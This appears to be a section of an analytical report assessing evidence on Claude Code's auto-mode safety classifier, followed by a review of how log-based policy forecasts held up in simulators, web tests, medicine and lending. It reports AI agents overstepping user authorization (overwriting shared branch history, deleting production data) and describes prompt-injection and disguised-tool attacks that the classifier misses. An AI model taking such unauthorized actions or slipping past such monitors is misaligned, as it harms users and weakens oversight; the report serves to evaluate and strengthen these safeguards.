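Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from real use in May and June 2026. Its researchers took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

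These sessions involve real projects and real consequences, which the experiment lacked. But the users chose their own mode, and that choice can depend on the stakes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who mostly uses auto mode but goes back to manual review for work that touches other teams. This confounding could make manual approval look worse than it is. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged high-stakes sessions and 2% of other flagged sessions. If high-stakes work made up 54% of the flagged manual sessions and 5% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

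That would be an extreme difference in the kind of work, so confounding may well explain only part of the gap. Confounding could also be making the gap smaller, because people may choose auto mode for long tasks that they don't intend to watch, which give the agent more chances to do damage.

The second problem is that these rates cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. At these rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever auto-mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

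The shares might differ because a blocked attempt to do something dangerous may itself trigger a flag. If so, auto mode will add many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, and the 2.4% would be low partly because the denominator is large. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions in each mode, the number flagged, and the results of grading a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

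Counts of blocked actions can't show how many dangerous actions the classifier stops, because some blocks are false alarms. Anthropic cites Gusto, a payroll company where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto could see this many denials even if none of the blocked actions were dangerous.

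### What the classifier misses

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March is based on 52 actions in which Claude Code had actually overstepped what its user wanted. With so few cases, the rate's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%.

Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage of the classifier, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the history of a shared branch.

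*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this weakness using 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. It examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier did not review. Even among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

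Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. They tested the version available in early April, and an action can exceed its authorization without doing serious damage. Still, their results are a warning about the cases where a user's own knowledge matters most.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. When Apollo tested again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. Both figures combine the shared attacks, which Anthropic could study, with a held-out set it never saw. On the held-out set alone, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those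 the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new one missed about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Commands planted among the testers' prompts | 11% |
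| Real oversteps by Claude Code | 17% |
| Oversteps on ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

Forecasting from these rates would require weighting them by how often each kind of action occurs, which none of these tests measures. If 90% of dangerous actions resembled the planted commands and 10% resembled the ambiguous requests, the classifier would miss 18% of them. If the split were even, it would miss 46%.

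Another outside test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence about whether the classifier can replace a human reviewer. The attacks were also designed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't measure how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

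Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior but asks for more independent evidence. He describes a software package with instructions to download some files before running its tests. The download tool steals data, but the command to run it looks routine, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published after the change, supports this concern. The study tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. On the first, a general test of coding-agent safety, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On the second, where a harmless-looking command runs a tool containing harmful code, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%.

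These figures may not apply to Claude Code as people normally use it. Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used an agent from another company, and the runs without approval took place in different software. They also didn't compare their results with human approval. A person who reads only the command would have the same difficulty, since the text doesn't show what the tool does.

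### How strong Anthropic's case is

Anthropic has to compare the classifier with the way people really use prompts, not with an ideal reviewer. A check that catches 14% of blatant dangers, and fewer as the day goes on, is weak and may make users feel safer than they are. The experiment and the flagged sessions support the same conclusion despite having different flaws, which counts in Anthropic's favor. The experiment is artificial, but the testers and the classifier faced the same commands, so self-selection can't explain the gap between them. Self-selection does affect the flagged sessions, but they involve real harm.

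Together they make it likely that auto mode reduces harm from plainly dangerous commands for a user who approves prompts out of habit. The case is much weaker for attentive users, ambiguous requests and edits that skip the classifier. Anthropic acknowledged part of this in March, when it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a default also applies to people who never read that advice. The classifier's standard rules partly make up for this by blocking production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and similar actions unless the user has clearly authorized them.

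### What would give a direct estimate

Anthropic could get about half of the answer from logs of manual sessions. It would run the classifier on each permission prompt and record the classifier's decision without acting on it. When a user approves a command that the classifier would have blocked, the command runs, so Anthropic can see from the log how much harm auto mode would have prevented, unless the agent would have found another way to do the same thing.

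The other half, the harm from commands that a user refuses and the classifier would allow, is missing because refused commands never run, so the logs don't show what harm they would have done. At a 97% approval rate, this part of the band contains at most 30,000 commands per million prompts. Anthropic can't use random release here, because that would mean running commands on people's computers after they have refused them.

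Anthropic could instead randomize the default, starting a random half of new accounts in manual mode and the rest in auto mode, and letting everyone switch freely. It would then compare the groups as first assigned, whatever mode people ended up using. This measures the effect of the default, which is what Anthropic has to decide on. Randomizing by account is better than by session because people's habits in one mode could affect how they behave in the other.

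The outcome should be the number of serious unrequested harms per account per month. Counting per session would be misleading if auto mode makes sessions longer. Graders would need to examine the flagged sessions and a random sample of unflagged ones, drawn at a known rate, without knowing which group a session came from.

The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly large. Suppose manual approval leads to one serious harm per 1,000 accounts a month and auto mode halves that rate. If the graders found every harm, Anthropic would need about 63,000 accounts in each group for a month to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic already has some of what it needs to run the trial, since it can turn auto mode off from its servers and has introduced related features in stages.

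The staggered introduction of the new default could partly substitute for a new trial. Pro, Max and Team accounts got it in August, while Enterprise and API users kept the old default for longer. Anthropic could compare how harm changed in the two groups over those weeks. The comparison would be fair only if harm would otherwise have followed the same trend in both, which is doubtful because one group consists largely of big companies with their own rules and administrators.

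## How well past estimates matched what happened

Researchers have checked log-based forecasts against later events in simulators, on websites and, in a more limited way, in lending. The forecasts were most accurate when a large log came from random choices with known probabilities. They were much less accurate when the new policy often took actions the old one rarely took, or when analysts had to guess the probabilities. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code did not produce a log-based forecast that anyone could check in this way.

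### Simulators with known answers

In a simulator, researchers can record one policy, estimate how another would do, and then run the second policy as often as they like to find the true answer. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 33 estimators in eight environments, from small artificial graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value, and counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one:

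| Estimator | Near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| Visit ratios | 19.0% |
| Self-normalized per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

An operator who always used MAGIC, the most successful method, would have missed the top group in 70% of cases. The operator also couldn't have identified those cases from the log, because a log doesn't contain the right answer.

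Doubly robust methods beat outcome models when data were plentiful or the outcome model was badly wrong. Simple outcome models were often more accurate when the environment was random or the analyst estimated the propensities poorly. These results contradict the common belief that doubly robust methods are always better.

Large differences between the two policies at each step can increase error more than long sessions do. Voloshin and colleagues found that lengthening a short task increased the error about tenfold, while making the policies differ more at each step increased it about a hundredfold, even though both changes allowed equally large total weights. (Ten steps with weights of up to 2 and two steps with weights of up to 32 both allow a total weight of 1,024.) So the company can't rely on short sessions to make up for a very low release probability.

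In Enduro, where a session lasts 1,000 steps, none of the outcome models clearly beat a plain average of the logged results. Using that average assumes that the new policy will do exactly as well as the old one, which for a safeguard would mean that loosening it adds no harm.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a benchmark of simulated control tasks such as making a robot walk or a mechanical hand open a door. Each task has 10 to 96 policies to evaluate. In the easier half of the benchmark, the log covers a wide range of situations and the policies were trained on it, so they behave much like the policies that produced it. The estimates there had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true values. In the harder half, where the log may come from human demonstrations or random movement and the policies were trained separately, the correlation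 was 0.25.

The best method also depended on the half and on how success was measured. Fitted Q-evaluation and learned simulators clearly beat importance sampling in the easier half. In the harder half, one version of fitted Q-evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. Another version of fitted Q-evaluation severely overrated poor policies on some tasks, which is the most dangerous mistake in a decision about safety.

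Fu and colleagues left propensities out of the DOPE benchmark because many real logs lack them, so they had to estimate them. This may have worsened the results of importance sampling and doubly robust methods, which Voloshin and colleagues found perform worse when the propensity estimates are poor.

Newer methods have been tested in much the same way. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) and *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) both use tasks from the harder half of DOPE, which the latter calls particularly challenging because the policies being evaluated may differ so much from the logged ones. Mandyam and colleagues report that their confidence intervals consistently contained the true value in several simulators and a set of hospital records, unlike those of earlier methods. In the 2026 test on language-model agents, even the best method got the scores themselves badly wrong.

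### Yahoo's front page

In November 2009, Yahoo! chose the main story on its front page at random from about 20 candidates for one group of visitors. Another group saw the story an algorithm rated most likely to be clicked. Li and colleagues used the random group's log to estimate the algorithm's click rate, then compared the estimate with the actual rate in the other group.

The method keeps only the visits in the random log where the random choice matched what the algorithm would have shown. With 20 stories, that is about one visit in 20, the same share as the company's 5% release. The log held about 40 million visits, so about 2 million were usable. The estimated click rate was very close to the real one on each of the ten days, and the error shrank with the square root of the number of usable visits, as the theory predicts.

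This match depended on Li and colleagues counting consecutive views of the same story as a single view. Visitors in the algorithm's group often saw the same story several times in a row, which probably made them less likely to click on it, while the random group kept seeing different ones. The adjustment was reasonable for comparing click rates, but it removed an effect of the new policy that could not appear in the random log. An operator can't similarly leave out harm that appears only under the looser safeguard.

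Li and colleagues also tested three algorithms that kept learning from clicks. The log for this test omitted some business rules, such as a requirement to show a certain story at a certain time, and these rules changed the live click rates by an unpredictable amount each day. The team therefore divided each algorithm's estimated click rate by its live rate and checked whether the ratio was the same across algorithms, rather than comparing the rates directly.

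For the two simpler algorithms, the ratio between their click rates was estimated and observed on each of 16 days, and a line fitted to these pairs had a slope of 1.02. A slope of 1 would mean the estimated and observed ratios were equal. For the simplest algorithm and a fully personalized one, the slope over 18 days was 1.11. The estimates were therefore more reliable for comparing algorithms than for predicting their click rates.

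This is good news for the company, which needs only the difference between two filters. But an 11% error is acceptable only if the number being estimated is small. For the 160 extra harms forecast for the released band, the error would be about 18 harms a month, but for the 5,000 harms from calls below the threshold, it would be 550, far more than the company's limit.

### Two policies on a shopping site

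Yahoo's log was unusually large, and every story in it had the same chance of appearing. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) tested estimators on a less even log in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly switched between two ways of recommending clothes. One chose items at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which shows an item more often if past clicks suggest that it may be the most popular. Because both ran live, researchers could use either one's log to forecast the other's click rate, then check the forecast against the actual rate. The data include the probability of every recommendation.

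Clicks were rare. For every 100,000 recommendations across all items, random choice got about 350 clicks and Thompson sampling about 500. In men's clothing the numbers were about 510 and 670. The table shows the typical error when Saito and colleagues used the Thompson sampling log to estimate the click rate of random choice, in clicks per 100,000 recommendations:

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 records | Men's, 10,000 records | Men's, 300,000 records |
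|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 190 | 49 | 368 | 79 |
| Outcome model alone | 80 | 103 | 304 | 77 |
| Doubly robust | 120 | 48 | 375 | 61 |
| Doubly robust, large weights reduced | 77 | 32 | 373 | 46 |

With 10,000 records, importance sampling's typical error was larger than the real difference between the two policies, which was 150 clicks. For men's clothing, every method's error was nearly twice the real difference or more. With 300,000 records, the errors were much smaller, but the methods ranked differently. The outcome model went from the best method for men's clothing to one of the two worst.

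So much data was necessary because the weights were uneven. A log of 300,000 records contains about 1,500 clicks. If they all had the same weight, the typical error would be under 3% of the click rate. Importance sampling had an error of 14%, which is what about 50 equally weighted clicks would give. On ZOZOTOWN's small log, which contained about 50 clicks, the same method had an error of 54%. The company's flat 5% release gives every harm the same weight, so its 8 harms give a relative error of about 34%.

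The method in the last row had the lowest error in every comparison that used the larger log, but the analyst has to choose how strongly to reduce the weights. Saito and colleagues tried an automatic rule for this. It picked the best of the settings they tested in one direction, but in the other its choice gave an error about a third larger than the best setting did. The analyst could know this only because both policies had run.

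### Criteo's 39 live tests

Criteo, an advertising company, tests changes to its recommendation system with A/B tests, which randomly divide traffic between the old version and the new one. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues revisited 39 of these tests, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations, in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018). For each test, they estimated from the old version's log alone how many more or fewer clicks the new version would get, then compared the estimate with the live result.

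Estimation was difficult even though Criteo had logged the propensities. Only about one recommendation in 1,000 leads to a click, and the team usually wanted to detect changes of about 1%. Each recommendation is also an ordered list of products. There are about 9 billion ordered lists of five products from a set of 100, so a new version can easily end up often showing lists that the old one almost never showed.

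As a result, ordinary importance sampling was so noisy that it could never have shown whether a change was good or bad. Clipping the weights did not solve the problem. In one test, the variance was acceptable only if the maximum weight was below about 100, while a guarantee of low bias required a maximum above $10^{23}$. Gilotte and colleagues chose 100 and tried different corrections for the missing weight:

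| Correction after clipping | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| One for the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| One for each group of similar cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| One for each case | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The first correction is self-normalization. Gilotte and colleagues show with an invented example why it can fail. Registered customers are 10% of the total and bring in 10 each, while the other 90% bring in 1 each, for an average of 1.9. A new version raises the value of registered customers to 12, so the true average becomes 2.1. But the new version treats registered customers most differently, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. After one overall correction the estimate is

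$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 1.8,$$

and the improvement looks like a loss. A separate correction for each kind of customer would give the right answer here. The team noticed several real tests with changes of this kind.

Criteo worried most about missing improvements, because it would never test the missed ones live. If the outcome were harm instead of clicks, the last column would show the share of real increases in harm that the estimate missed. Clipping without a correction would have missed nearly two thirds of them, and the best method about one in six. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with the live results, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in those results. With only 39 tests, the differences between neighboring rows are uncertain.

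The company's problem is easier in one respect, because a new threshold changes only the calls in the band, while a new recommendation system can change every list it shows.

Recent studies use off-policy methods to improve live tests. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) compares two algorithms through a hypothetical one in between. The errors in the two estimates then tend to go in the same direction, so they partly cancel when the analyst subtracts one estimate from the other. The method chose the wrong algorithm less often than an ordinary comparison of averages. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) also uses the overlap between two policies to reduce the variance of live tests. An operator could use such methods once a limited trial of the looser filter is running, but they don't replace a forecast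 made beforehand.

### Treating sepsis

Medical researchers have relied heavily on old records to evaluate new treatment policies, because hospitals can't casually try them on patients. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, published by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in 2018. It was trained on intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its policy scored higher than the doctors' actual decisions in an importance-sampling estimate. In a separate set of records, deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

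Neither result shows what would happen if doctors followed the policy. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendations may have been less ill to begin with. Doctors also don't record the probability of each decision, so the researchers had to estimate it from the available information, which may leave out something the doctor saw at the bedside.

Gottesman and colleagues warned that estimates of this kind can depend on very few patients. A patient counts fully toward the estimate only if the doctors made nearly every decision as the new policy would have. Suppose the policy recommends a particular dose every four hours for three days, and doctors choose that dose 70% of the time, independently at each step. All 18 decisions would then match for only 0.16% of patients, or 16 in 10,000. Jeter and colleagues examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients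 and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy.

We can't judge from the dispute how accurate the original estimate was, because the 2018 study did not treat anyone according to the policy. Tang and Wiens note in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* that most medical work of this kind has the same limitation. They propose asking clinicians what they think would have happened under a different treatment and using the answers to fill gaps in the log.

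Counting each of the doctor's answers as a new record would bias the estimate. Suppose half of patients recover under any treatment and half never do. The log contains one of each, and the doctor adds that the patient who recovered would also have recovered under the other treatment. Two of the three records now show a recovery, although the true rate is one half. Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's weight between the real outcome and the doctor's answers, so each patient still counts once.

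Their method did better than ordinary importance sampling in simulated problems, even when some answers were wrong or missing. The company could ask engineers similar questions about blocked calls, but it would need to release some of those calls at random to find out how often the engineers are right.

### Lending to refused applicants

Lenders usually use reject inference to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted, based on the records of accepted applicants. A lender may apply its existing model to the refused applicants, or give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. Weighting works only if the lender accepted some applicants of every kind.

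Checking these predictions requires lending to people the usual rule would refuse. In 2003 Banasik, Crook and Thomas used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could build a model from only the applicants a stricter rule would have accepted and then test it on the rest. At the lender's normal cutoff, this model was nearly as accurate as one built from all applicants. But models built from only the safest applicants did worse on the whole population, and testing them on equally safe people overstated their accuracy.

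Crook and Banasik found a year later that reject inference helped little. Applying the existing model to refused applicants left the results almost unchanged, and reweighting could make them worse. This fits the earlier warning about training a model of harm on calls that score below 50.

These studies measured how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, but the company needs to know how many harms to expect. As in the bail studies, ranking cases well is not enough to set a limit on harm.

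### How the conditions compare

None of these comparisons concerns a safeguard on an AI agent. There seems to be no published case where an operator used logs to forecast how much extra harm loosening an agent's safeguard would cause, then counted the harm afterward. The closest cases are Waymo's forecast for driving without a safety operator and OpenAI's forecasts for new models, but both relied on simulation, and OpenAI changed the model rather than the safeguard.

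Among the cases with known propensities, the tests at Yahoo and ZOZOTOWN most resemble the company's random release, because their estimates also concerned single decisions. Their success is only partly reassuring. Those tests had hundreds of thousands or millions of records, while the company has 1,000 released calls, and agents can react to a decision in ways that a web page can't.

| Case | Change in policy | Propensities | Outcome | Match with the truth |
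|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, news | Large | Known | Clicks, rate not published | Close after adjustments |
| Saito and colleagues, clothes | Large | Known | Rare (0.35% for all items) | Typical error of 9% to 29% with 300,000 records |
| Gilotte and colleagues, advertising | Small effect on clicks, large change in the lists shown | Known | Rare (about 0.1%) | Correlation from −0.15 to 0.49 |
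| Voloshin and colleagues, simulators | Small to large | Known or estimated | Varied | No consistent winner |
| Fu and colleagues, easier half | Smaller | Estimated | Simulated task scores | Rank correlation of 0.69 |
| Fu and colleagues, harder half | Larger | Estimated | Simulated task scores | Rank correlation of 0.25 |
| AI Clinician, sepsis | Large | Estimated | Common (death) | Unknown, since nobody ran the policy |
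| Reject inference, loans | Small to large | Zero for applicants below a fixed cutoff | Fairly common (default) | Little or no gain from the inference |
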